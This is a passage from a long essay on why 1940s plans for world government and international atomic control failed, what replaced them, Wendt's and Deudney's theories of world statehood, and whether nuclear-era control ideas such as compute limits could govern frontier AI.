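Connecticut took longer to reverse course. In 1949, a year after its voters backed the federalists, its legislature called for a constitutional convention so that the United States could help draft a world constitution. The call stayed on the books for about seventy years or longer, until the state's lower house voted unanimously to rescind it, as Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* reported. Perhaps most legislators had forgotten about it.

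In 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill to deny money to any organisation that promoted "one world government or world citizenship". The main target was UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture. UWF's numbers, which Yoder takes mostly from its own records, fell as follows:

| Year | Members | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | About 45,000 | Not given |
| 1951 | About 40,000 | Over $180,000 |
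| 1956 | About 17,000 | About $65,000 |

UWF lost only about a tenth of its members by 1951, but more than half of the rest over the next five years. This timing fits a slower cause, such as the stigma of membership, better than it fits the invasion of Korea, which would probably have caused the steepest losses in the first year of the war. In California a radio broadcaster called a high school teacher a communist because she belonged to UWF. She won more than $50,000 in damages in 1953, but her experience may still have made other teachers wary of joining.

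Yoder also blames the federalists themselves. He thinks UWF stopped believing its own argument that nationalism threatened everyone and started competing with its accusers over who was the better American. Its 1950 general assembly reaffirmed that a federation should include every nation, but a year later UWF endorsed a partial federation if the Soviet Union could not or would not join. In 1951 Meyer took a government post that turned out to be in the CIA. Norman Cousins, who became president in 1952, thought members were too quick to deny every charge, yet he answered an American Legion heckler by recalling that a communist-front audience had once booed him.

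UWF became timid, but Yoder does not show that boldness would have saved it, and he admits that nobody can prove how events would have gone. The Chicago committee's draft constitution made no concessions to American nationalism, yet the committee stopped publishing its magazine in 1951. A bolder UWF might have kept a smaller and more convinced membership. Without the Korean War, the decline might have been slower and Usborne's convention might have met, but the Soviet bomb, the Berlin blockade and the hunt for communists had already made Americans less willing to consider world government.

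### What came instead

Later governments achieved some of the aims people had in the 1940s, so "failure" is too simple a word. The main replacement for the Atomic Development Authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 and which was founded in July 1957 with Soviet and American support. Eisenhower wanted governments to give uranium from their stockpiles to the agency, which would share it out for peaceful use. The IAEA's statute still allows it to take custody of surplus bomb material, but governments have never used this provision. In practice the agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert their nuclear material to weapons.

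Governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help others to get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The world thus adopted something close to the scheme that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had unanimously rejected, in which states make promises and inspectors check them.

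| Aim of the 1940s | What exists in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No state has atomic weapons | Nine states have about 12,000 warheads | Failed |
| The bomb does not spread to many countries | Nearly every state without the bomb has promised not to build one | Mostly achieved |
| An international body owns the dangerous plants | States and companies own them | Failed |
| Inspectors can enter every country | They can visit declared sites in most countries, and other sites in many | Partly achieved |
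| No veto protects a violator | The IAEA's board can report a violator by majority vote, but the Security Council can veto punishment | Half achieved |
| Nations share the peaceful benefits | The IAEA and the treaty both provide for this | Mostly achieved |
| No arms race | Two superpowers had one, then limited it by treaty for about fifty years | Mostly failed |
| A world federation | Nothing of the kind | Failed |

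The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is up from one in 1946, but fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might exist by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in the 1990s.

The treaty alone does not explain the low number. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. The treaty probably helped by letting each government see that its neighbours were holding back too.

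International ownership, the central idea of the American plan, has almost disappeared. The nearest thing to it is a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The reserve is about enough to fill one large power reactor.

Baruch and Gromyko each got part of what they wanted on punishment. No country has a veto on the IAEA's board, which reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions because Russia and China agreed to them. In 2022 those two vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions. States have also acted without the Council, as Wallace expected. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

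Baruch had left open whether a state could withdraw from his system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice if a country decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The later arms treaties are a rough test of why the plans of 1946 failed. Two of the obstacles that Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise, unequal power and intrusive inspection, had shrunk by 1972, when American and Soviet leaders signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles. The two forces were about equal, and each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite instead of admitting inspectors. The two governments still distrusted each other, so distrust cannot have been enough to prevent every agreement.

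The 1972 treaty limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides went on to put more warheads on each missile. The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Later treaties and the end of the Cold War brought deep cuts, and each side let the other's inspectors onto its bases. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

The federalists came closest to success on their principle that world law should apply to individuals. The International Criminal Court has been able to try individuals for genocide and war crimes since 2002, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined. The federalists also lobbied for a conference to revise the UN Charter. In 1955 the General Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", but none has met.

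## Is a world state inevitable, or is restraint enough? Wendt and Deudney

After the 1950s few political scientists took world government seriously, but a small group returned to the question around 2000. Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state will come whether or not anyone sets out to create one. Daniel Deudney, whose work Wendt draws on, argued that nuclear weapons require states to bind one another, preferably without a world state.

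People often merge the claim that humanity needs a common authority with the claim that it will get one. But humanity could need such an authority and fail to create it, or get one it could have done without. Einstein tended to combine the claims, since he thought a world government both necessary and inevitable. Wendt and Deudney defend them separately, which makes it easier to see what evidence bears on each.

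### Why weapons are not enough

For Wendt, a world state must have a monopoly on legitimate force, and its members must think of themselves as a "we". He chose this strict definition because someone using a looser one could claim that the United Nations and the World Trade Organization already amount to a world state.

He is much less demanding about how a world state is organised. States could keep their own armies, cultures, economies and local politics, as long as a common body could make and enforce binding decisions about how the armies were used. The world would not need a president. He thinks a completed European Union (EU), extended to the whole planet, would qualify. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, a talk at an American college, suggested a slogan for it: no national violence without UN authorisation. The minimalist federalists of the 1940s would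 have recognised the idea, although most of them also wanted a world police force. They might have asked who would enforce a decision against the United States if it kept its army.

Wendt starts from the security dilemma, which drives states to arm against one another. States that develop better weapons win wars, other states copy the weapons, and every state then needs a more destructive arsenal to be as safe as before. Over centuries, war between equals becomes more and more destructive. In Wendt's account, anarchy therefore leads states to build the weapons that eventually make it intolerable.

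He does not think this is enough to produce a world state, for two reasons. One comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Hobbes argued that people without a government should accept a ruler because any of them could kill any other. But a murderer can hope to survive, while a government that attacks another nuclear state cannot. Nuclear states may therefore prefer a stand-off to a common ruler, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

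His other reason is that Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing state, but not how frightened people who distrust each other would create one. Even if they agreed to try, the new state's soldiers would all be armed, with nobody above them to protect them from each other. This is a version of the transition problem, and fear of atomic war does not solve it.

### The struggle for recognition

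Wendt takes the missing motive from Hegel, the German philosopher, who thought people fight for recognition as well as for safety. To recognise someone in this sense is to accept them as a person with rights, whom one may not kill or use as one likes. Wendt distinguishes recognition from esteem, such as a reputation for being clever or good, because the law can guarantee rights but cannot make people admire each other.

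An actor might like to receive recognition without giving any. A master gets it from his slave, but it is worth little because he does not think the slave's opinion counts, and the slave will look for a way out. Wendt admits that such arrangements can last for centuries, because people may be too frightened or badly organised to resist, and may have been raised to believe they deserve no better. He claims only that unequal orders break down in the long run. As evidence that the desire for recognition is strong, he points out that people risk their lives in wars and revolutions, which would be strange if they mainly wanted to stay alive.

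Nations matter here because most people have their rights as members of one. A state protects its own citizens' rights but may lawfully kill foreigners in a war, whatever they have done as individuals. In his 2015 talk, Wendt used the American invasion of Iraq as an example. Thousands of Iraqis died, and neither they nor their families could hold the American government to account. Nobody's recognition is complete as long as states keep the right to decide on war for themselves.

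*Emergence of World Statehood*, a chapter in the recent book *World Statehood*, compares Wendt's theory with the debates of the 1940s. It calls the theory an improvement because it explains how a community forms, whereas the older realists had mostly contrasted existing communities with a future world state. This is a real improvement, since Niebuhr had said that a government needs a community first, and the federalists never convincingly explained where a world community would come from. The chapter also finds it unclear what kind of claim Wendt is making, and much of the criticism of him concerns this ambiguity.

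### Five stages

Wendt describes five ways of organising the world, each of which solves a problem in the one before it.

| Stage | How states treat one another | Why it does or does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | Strong states conquer weak ones, which rebel if the conqueror denies them equality. Equal states wear each other out |
| Society of states | As rivals that may fight limited wars but not destroy each other | Wars become more expensive, and citizens object to dying when nobody threatens their country's existence |
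| World society | As neighbours who settle disputes peacefully | No state has a duty to help another if an aggressor appears |
| Collective security | As friends who defend one another | Help is voluntary, and any state can leave and rearm |
| World state | As members under a law that a common authority enforces | Everyone has secure recognition, so no internal pressure destroys it |

These are ideal types, and few periods of history fit one exactly. States can also slip back, as they did in the Second World War. Wendt thinks that even if Germany and Japan had conquered the world, eventually either the conquered peoples would have broken away or the conquerors would have recognised them as equals and created a world state.

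The step to collective security has the clearest logic. Suppose countries A and B have been at peace so long that they no longer guard their border. Country C then threatens B but not A. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on an unguarded border, so A has a reason to defend B. States that think like a team should survive better, and in time most of the survivors will think that way.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. In 1938 France abandoned its ally Czechoslovakia to Germany. It suffered for this within two years, when the German army invaded France with several hundred Czech-built tanks. Wendt's argument requires this kind of punishment, but other governments have since abandoned allies and suffered much less.

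Wendt calls the last step, from collective security to a world state, the most difficult in the argument. States that reliably defend each other seem to have everything they need, and Kant stopped at about this point. Wendt has three replies:

- The memory of earlier wars would discourage states from going back.
- States that already help one another would lose little by making the duty binding, and would find it hard to justify a refusal to themselves.
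- Recognition that depends on another state's goodwill is a kind of charity. Only an enforceable right is secure.

The third reply explains that weak countries would want a world state because they depend on the goodwill of strong ones. That reason doesn't apply to great powers, which can go to war when they choose, keep out immigrants, and have little to fear from most of their neighbours. Wendt answers that weapons will spread until small states and armed groups can threaten the powerful, and in 2003 he gave North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples. He also expects smaller countries to merge into new great powers. He thinks the strongest states will eventually prefer a common law to a growing number of threats.

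This is the weakest part of the theory. Wendt introduced recognition because fear was not enough to create a world state, but here he relies on fear again to bring in the states that matter most. Only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states since he wrote, so the threat has also grown slowly. Great powers have so far responded to such threats with sanctions and bombing, as the United States did with Iran in 2025, rather than offering to share their sovereignty. If that keeps working well enough, they could stay outside world law for a very long time.

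### Explaining by an end state

Wendt calls his theory teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end it moves towards. Most social scientists reject such explanations because something that has not happened yet cannot cause anything. Wendt agrees that it cannot. He compares the international system to a puppy, which does not try to become a dog but will become one unless disease or death prevents it. Someone who did not know what an adult dog looks like would struggle to explain why the puppy changes as it does.

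In Wendt's account, the driving force is instability. The rules that states accept still allow some behaviour that causes trouble, such as limited wars, and states respond with stricter rules. Those rules leave other problems, and the process continues until nothing inside the system upsets it. Wendt calls this stable condition an "attractor", a term from the study of self-organising systems for a condition that a system tends towards and then stays in.

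Such a process can produce an outcome nobody chose. Wendt cites a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which white families differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. The least tolerant leave first, which raises the black share and prompts the next families to leave, until the neighbourhood is entirely black, even though hardly any of the white families had objected to living in a mixed one.

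Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable is hard to test because there is only one international system, and nobody has seen how it ends, whereas biologists know that puppies become dogs because people have watched many puppies grow up. Wendt acknowledges the difficulty and suggests three sources of evidence: the history of political units, the way existing states formed, and computer simulations.

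Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC. Today there are fewer than 200 states. (In his talk Wendt placed the larger number 5,000 years ago, which would make the decline slower.) If the number fell by a constant proportion, it halved about every 260 years, and going from 200 states to one would take nearly 2,000 more years. Wendt guessed "100–200(?) years" (the question mark is his), and an earlier draft said 100. He insisted that the theory does not depend on the date, and the long decline supports the direction he predicts much better than it supports his guess.

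It may not support the direction either. Much of the decline came from conquest, which has become rarer since 1945, partly because of nuclear weapons. The UN had 51 members at the end of 1945 and has 193 now. Wendt counts the increase in his favour, since peoples who have won recognition can later join a larger union as equals. He wrote that most of the world's population lived in empires in 1945, but the UN usually puts the number in dependent territories at 750 million, about a third. He may have counted other subject peoples. His point about equality is still reasonable, and Vavilov and his colleagues had raised a similar worry about colonies in their reply to Einstein.

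The word "inevitable" needs qualifying. Wendt's comparison allows for a puppy that dies, so his theory must allow for a world that destroys itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a world state forms and a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe after which no state will ever exist again. The chance that the world state comes first is 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 83 per cent. If the two yearly chances were equal, it would be 50 per cent. A nuclear war that left enough survivors to rebuild would only delay the outcome, but the campaigners of the 1940s also worried about a catastrophe that would end all states permanently.

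The yearly chance of a world state forming also has to stay high enough over time. If it began at 0.5 per cent and halved every fifty years because states grew more comfortable with deterrence, the chance that a world state would ever form would be about 30 per cent. So Wendt has to show that the pressure towards a world state will persist, not just that it exists today.

### Choice and disagreement

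Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable was awkward given his earlier work. He had helped found constructivism, which holds that the interests and identities of states depend on what people believe and do. His best-known article, from 1992, argued that anarchy is what states make of it.

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) rejected Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. He thought a constructivist could only call it possible, because history can move backwards as well as forwards. He also thought Wendt contradicted himself by relying on people's struggle for recognition to drive history while denying that their choices could lead to any other outcome.

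Wendt had tried to answer this in advance. In his theory, no government has to take a particular step at a particular time, and states may reach a world state by many routes, some far bloodier than others. In his reply to Shannon (2005), he said that teleological thinking adds an awareness of how each person's daily conduct helps or hinders the outcome, hope that a world state will exist, and the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These may be good reasons to think in terms of end states, but none is evidence that the world has only one end state.

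People can choose freely and still produce a predictable total, as when an insurance company predicts how many drivers will crash next year. But the insurer has millions of customers, whose odd choices mostly cancel out, while a world state needs the consent or defeat of a handful of great powers. Shannon's objection is strongest here, because if one of those powers refuses for three centuries, nothing cancels that out.

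In his 2015 talk, Wendt moved some way towards Deudney. He still called a world state inevitable, but now thought that explaining why required showing that it was desirable. He argued that even a peaceful world made up entirely of liberal democracies would contradict its own principles. On democratic principles, power should answer to the people it affects, but Canadians have no vote on American decisions that affect them every day. On liberal principles, accidents of birth should not decide people's chances in life, but immigration controls make those chances depend on whether someone is born in the United States or Bangladesh. He expects such contradictions to push democracies towards a common authority.

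People can live with contradictions in their principles for a long time, though, and some would reject the principles before they gave up the border. Others may think the result undesirable. One objection is that in a world without enemies, people would have nothing left to sacrifice themselves for, and would lose the courage and devotion that wars between nations have sometimes brought out. The process depends on persuading people, so it can fail for any of these reasons, whether or not they are good ones.

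In 2025 another critic made a related objection, drawing on the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Oakeshott distinguished associations whose members share only rules of conduct, like the users of a road, from those whose members pursue a common purpose, like the employees of a firm. Wendt describes states as if they were gradually joining an association of the second kind, with a single idea of a just order. The critic argues that states can pursue a common order with equal conviction and mean opposite things by it, so the struggle over who "we" are need not end in agreement.

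The example is the UN Security Council between 2012 and 2022. In June 2016 Russia and China issued a joint declaration on promoting international law, which presented their opposition to outside intervention as a defence of the UN's founding principles. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution, sponsored by more than eighty states, against its invasion of Ukraine. The Council's majority then used a procedural vote, which no veto can block, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. American officials argued that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained. Vladimir Putin answered that the United States was the one undermining the Charter, and the American and Russian governments both claimed to speak for the international community.

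Ten years of quarrels in one institution undermine Wendt's assumption that states which use the same legal language are moving toward a shared identity. They cannot refute his theory as a whole, because it covers centuries and allows for setbacks.

### Whether a world state would hold together

If a world state could form and then collapse, Wendt's theory might describe a cycle rather than an end state. He admits that an outside shock could break one up temporarily, but thinks it would re-form. He therefore has to show that nothing inside a world state would regularly destroy it, and he considers three dangers.

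A world state that held a monopoly of force without treating its members as equals might be despotic. Wendt thinks such a state would not last, because the people it oppressed would keep struggling for recognition. He considers despotism unlikely in a world state that recognised everyone equally. He also asks whether the present system is any better, given that a powerful state can kill foreigners and answer to nobody.

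A world state would have the power to stop a region from seceding, and would treat an attempt as a crime. But force has often failed to hold states together, so Wendt also relies on recognition. He expects peoples who have it to be content to stay.

Nations define themselves partly against foreigners, and a world state would have none. Wendt suggests that its citizens could define themselves against the past, as modern Germans do against the Nazi period. This contrast may weaken with time. Very few living Germans were adults then, and citizens of a world state would eventually know anarchy only from schoolbooks.

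Secession seems the most serious of these. Luis Cabrera (2015), in *On World Government*, warned that "the cure (paradoxically) may well be worse than the disease", because a world state built quickly to protect people from nuclear war could bring constant secessionist conflict to places that had been fairly safe. This objection is strong against the federalists of the 1940s, who wanted to unite recent enemies within a few years, but weaker against Wendt, who expects identities to change before institutions do.

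But people who have equal rights sometimes still want to leave a state. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995, and 45 per cent of Scottish voters chose independence in 2014. Wendt could reply that these nations still lacked full recognition as groups. But then the only way to tell whether a group has enough recognition is to see whether it stays.

The Czechs and Slovaks are a better case for Wendt. They dissolved their common state peacefully in 1993, and both joined the EU in 2004. Separation may have made it easier for them to accept a larger union. But if world states broke up as ordinary states do, the world might spend much of its time without one. Suppose that in any year a world state had a 0.5 per cent chance of forming if none existed, and a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking up if one did. Over the very long run, the world would be in anarchy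 half the time. People could still call a world state inevitable, but it would not be a permanent end state.

### Deudney on anarchy and hierarchy

Deudney does not claim to know where history is going. He set out his republican security theory most fully in *Bounding Power* (2007), and he presents it as a recovery of an old republican tradition. Its central claim is that people can lose their protection from violence by having either too little government above them or too much.

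Deudney argues that how much government groups need depends on how easily they can hurt each other, which he calls violence interdependence. Two villages on opposite sides of a mountain range can live in anarchy for centuries because neither can do the other much harm, but two families in the same valley cannot safely do so because either could kill the other in its sleep. Whether anarchy is tolerable between two groups therefore depends on their weapons and transport.

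Weapons and transport have both improved, so the area within which anarchy is dangerous has grown. In 1812 Napoleon's army needed almost twelve weeks to march from the Russian border to Moscow. A long-range missile can travel between any two countries in about half an hour. According to Wendt, Deudney compares states in the past to billiard balls, which survive most collisions, and states now to eggs. The same thing happened on a smaller scale at the end of the Middle Ages, when artillery could break castle walls and kings absorbed the lands of nobles who could no longer protect them. Nuclear weapons have made states vulnerable in the same way, but across the whole planet.

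Deudney calls the resulting belief "nuclear one-worldism." It is a version of the one-world argument of the 1940s, and he defends its claim that unrestrained anarchy is no longer safe. He does not conclude that states will do anything about the danger. In his theory, new weapons come from outside politics and change what people need, but people can fail to get it. For example, the Greek cities never formed a lasting union, and Macedon and then Rome conquered them. He therefore considers integration at most probable.

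Many people who accept this argument fear a world state, and the same theory explains why. A ruler strong enough to stop everyone from fighting is also strong enough to rob or kill them. Citizens of an oppressive state can sometimes flee abroad or get help from its rivals, but under a world state they could do neither. Nuclear weapons make this danger worse because decisions about them have to be quick. An American president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress, and Deudney sees something despotic in that even in a republic. A world government that alone held nuclear weapons would have this power without any outside check. It would replace anarchy with hierarchy, which he considers equally dangerous.

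### Negarchy and the early American union

Deudney calls the alternative negarchy, an order in which the parts restrain one another and none rules. It differs from anarchy because the parts are bound, and from hierarchy because nobody above them has unchecked power. His main example is the American union from 1787 to the Civil War, which he calls the Philadelphian System after the city where delegates wrote the Constitution.

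The Constitution divided control of force so that no single body could use it freely:

- Only Congress could declare war and raise armies, and it could not fund an army for more than two years at a time.
- The president commanded the army but could not create or pay for it.
- The states could not keep troops or warships in peacetime without the consent of Congress, so they could not easily arm against each other.
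- The states did keep militias and appointed the officers, so the federal government could not easily overpower them.

In 1860 the regular U.S. army had about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million people. The individual states were not sovereign in the European sense, and the federal government was not a European-style state either, since it had no monopoly of force.

This union was still a federation by the federalists' definitions, so Deudney's disagreement with them is partly about words. They also differ in substance over weapons. The Montreux congress wanted a federal force strong enough to defeat any member, while negarchy requires that nobody be able to overpower the rest. For nuclear weapons, this principle favours agreements that reduce them, slow down their use and divide the authority to launch them. It would count against the 1946 plan if the Atomic Development Authority had become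 the only body in the world able to make a bomb. The consultants' plan to spread its plants among rival countries partly met this objection.

Deudney sorts answers to the nuclear problem into repair, reform and revolution, according to how much of the existing order they would change. The thinkers of the 1940s roughly fit these categories. Brodie wanted to repair the system of states by making deterrence reliable. Supporters of arms control wanted to reform it by placing binding limits on what states could do with their weapons. Einstein and the federalists wanted a revolution that would remove military sovereignty altogether. Deudney's own view is hard to place because he thinks the revolutionaries were right about how dangerous anarchy had become, but the restraints he recommends look more like a very thorough reform. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* likewise contrasts scholars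 who want a formal world state with those who want something much looser.

### Whether restraint can work among unlike states

Critics doubt that the American model would work in the world as it is. The thirteen states were already a community, as Niebuhr reminded the federalists. They were also republics, and the Constitution guaranteed each of them a republican government. This matters to negarchy because restraints depend on someone pointing out when a government breaks them. A newspaper or an opposition party could do this in Virginia, but nobody could safely do it in Stalin's Soviet Union, and it remains dangerous in several nuclear-armed states today.

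The example also ended in civil war. The states disagreed about slavery, eleven tried to leave, and perhaps 700,000 people died. The restraints had kept the peace among the states for about seventy years, a little less than the time since the first Soviet nuclear test. The restraints also did not protect people outside the union, which expanded by taking land from Native Americans and Mexico.

The best evidence for Deudney comes from the late Cold War, when two governments with opposite ideas of politics did restrain each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. They needed counting rules and access to bases to do this, but not a shared republican culture. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

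This points to a difficulty that the critics' argument about culture only partly explains. If members can leave an agreement when they like, it restrains them only while they want it to. If the others can force them to stay, as the northern states forced the southern ones, the union is quite hierarchical. Negarchy has to lie between these. The early American union left unclear whether states could secede, which may have helped it survive as long as it did, but war eventually settled the question. Deudney needs an arrangement that is hard enough to leave that no member does so lightly, but that gives no one the power to punish those who leave. Nuclear states have not yet built a lasting arrangement of this kind.

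### What the failure of the 1940s counts for

The collapse of the Baruch Plan and of the federalist movement is weak evidence against Wendt's theory, because five years is a short time in a process that he expects to take centuries. He also told the website Science 2.0 that the struggle for recognition is the most important driver of a world state, and that technology plays a subsidiary role. In 1945 the technology changed suddenly, but Americans and Russians regarded each other much as before, or worse. On his theory, an attempt to create a common authority at that point should have failed.

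The talks themselves do not support Wendt, because they cannot show that the Soviet government insisted on its veto out of a desire for recognition. Its insistence can look like a demand to be treated as an equal, but a government that cared only about its safety, and knew that it would always be outvoted, would have done the same.

A more useful test would look at the three signs Wendt gave in 2015 that the world was moving toward a single state: the long decline in the number of states, the growing unity of the EU, and the tendency of great powers to ask the UN for permission before using force. Since then Britain has left the EU, though the remaining members have moved closer together on defence. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine. The Security Council last authorised outside powers to use force against a sitting government in 2011, over Libya.

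These events should lower anyone's confidence in a world state by 2200. They cannot refute the theory, because Wendt allows for steps backwards and sets no limit on their number or length. Only two kinds of evidence seem able to seriously weaken it. One would be a stable alternative, such as several centuries in which great powers neither fought nor moved towards a common law. The other would be a finding that unions that gave their member peoples equal rights lasted no longer than unions that did not. Historians could already test this, but they would have to decide what counts as equal rights before looking at which unions broke up, or the theory would pass automatically.

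The failure of the 1940s does not count against Deudney's claim either, since people can need something and not get it. But between 1945 and 1963 the nuclear states accepted almost no binding restraints on their weapons, their arsenals grew to about 30,000 warheads, and there was no nuclear war. Anyone who thought in 1945 that survival required binding restraint within a decade or two was probably wrong, or else the world was lucky. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 makes luck a serious possibility.

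Deudney could add that the treaties from 1963 onwards supplied part of the restraint he thinks necessary and are one reason the peace lasted. This is plausible but hard to check, because the same years brought missile submarines, better warning systems and more experience in handling crises. The expiry of New START seems to offer a way to test the claim.

Peace alone would settle the question very slowly. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent if restraint is unnecessary, and 2 per cent without treaties if Deudney is right. A peaceful year without treaties is then only slightly more likely if restraint is unnecessary, and it would take about 227 such years for the evidence to favour that view by ten to one. A war in the first year would be stronger evidence than a peaceful year, but it would favour Deudney by only two to one, and few people would be able to use that evidence.

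Near misses happen more often than wars, so they could provide more evidence in less time. If false alarms and dangerous encounters became more common when treaties lapsed and less common when governments restored them, that would support Deudney even if no war followed. If they became rarer while arsenals grew without limits, that would count against him. But governments hide near misses. The public did not learn of Stanislav Petrov's 1983 false alarm until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

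## Plans to control AI on the atomic model

Wendt and Deudney wrote about states and nuclear weapons. Since about 2015, other writers have asked whether governments could reuse the plans of the 1940s to control AI. Most worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and about superintelligence, an AI that would far surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of this kind. They cover the early history of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and the regulation of nuclear power stations. She found that their authors use the nuclear analogy in three ways:

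- They borrow its concepts, such as deterrence and stability, to describe how rivals in AI might behave.
- They look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord, for example, takes the spying on the Manhattan Project as a warning against leaving AI safety work until the last moment, because rivals would soon steal whatever lead a developer was counting on.
- They use the plans of 1946 to make bold proposals respectable, since a great power once officially offered to give up a monopoly.

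Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that none of these uses needs a close resemblance, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a good answer, but copying a mechanism requires more, because the two cases must share whatever made the mechanism work. The Acheson–Lilienthal rule against national uranium mines, for example, made sense only because every bomb began with uranium. The lesson that neither rival will disarm first depends on fear rather than physics, so it carries over much more easily.

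Hatz's sample also favours the analogy, because she included only English-language works that drew lessons from the nuclear case. This excluded work in Chinese and most work by writers who thought the analogy worthless.

### Uranium and compute

A company trains a frontier model by running tens of thousands of chips for months, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the model performs well. People measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute, meaning the chips that do this work, is the most popular candidate for AI's equivalent of uranium because it consists of physical objects, unlike ideas and data.

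The supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But General Groves's supposed near-monopoly of uranium did not hold the Soviet Union back for long, and China has at least as strong a reason to build its own chip industry. The concentration of chipmaking shows that control is possible now, but it is little guide to how long control will last.

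Chips also go out of date in a few years, while uranium does not, so a supplier of chips has continuing influence over its customers. Trump seemed to reason this way in November 2026, when he suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The more serious difference is in how much material a dangerous project needs. A bomb still takes a few kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945, because physics sets the minimum. Nobody knows of such a minimum for AI. Governments have often used 10^26 FLOP as the size above which a training run deserves scrutiny. If a chip does about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for the leading chip of 2023, such a run needs about 35,000 chips for 100 days. If better methods then cut the compute needed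 for the same result by two-thirds every year, after four years about 430 chips could produce it in the same 100 days. A fixed limit would by then miss most of what it was meant to catch, so any agency would have to keep lowering it, and each time more companies and universities would have to submit to inspection.

Large data centres are easy to find. Belfield thinks the biggest training run of 2030 could draw five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Smaller sites are harder to find because chips give off no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues point out in work reviewed by Hatz. A building full of chips also looks the same from outside whatever the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal for an auditor to send puzzles to chips at random. A late answer would show that a chip is busy, possibly with an unreported training run, but not what it is computing.

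Inspectors would also have to monitor trained models, which, unlike bombs, can be copied. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can run the copy on far fewer chips than it took to train the model.

Civil and dangerous uses of AI overlap even more than those of atomic energy did in 1946. Any laboratory can measure the enrichment of uranium, and a reactor does not need 90 per cent. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run a cyberattack, and one model may help both a vaccine researcher and somebody making a weapon. Most plans therefore draw the line by the size of the training run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by arguing that tests of a model cannot find dangers that nobody has thought to look for. They are right about tests, but size is only a rough guide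 to danger, whereas the consultants of 1946 could draw their line by what a plant was able to make.

Truman could offer to hand over Oak Ridge because his government owned it, but private companies now do most of the work on AI. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that a Stanford index counted for 2022. In 2021 Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory as the American government gave to all non-defence academic research in AI. In 1946 only the United States had vested interests in atomic energy, but an international body for AI today would have to take something from shareholders in several countries and from governments that rely on those companies to compete with China.

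Lastly, a nuclear arsenal reaches a point where more bombs add little. Zaidi and Dafoe, much like Brodie, place that point where a state could still retaliate after a surprise attack, and they see no obvious equivalent for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missiles in 1972 partly because each already had enough. A government that expects every improvement in AI to be worth having will never think it has enough, which makes a treaty harder to reach.

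### What has changed since 2021

Parts of Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 list of differences between atomic energy and AI are out of date. They described AI as more public and widely held than the atomic secrets. The basic science is still public and widely held, and some companies release their models' weights, but the leading developers now guard their best models closely. When OpenAI published one simple measure of its progress in November 2026, it called the figure competitively sensitive, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

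They also thought AI was cheaper to enter than atomic work. That is still true for anyone adapting an existing model, but Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which only a few companies or states can pay.

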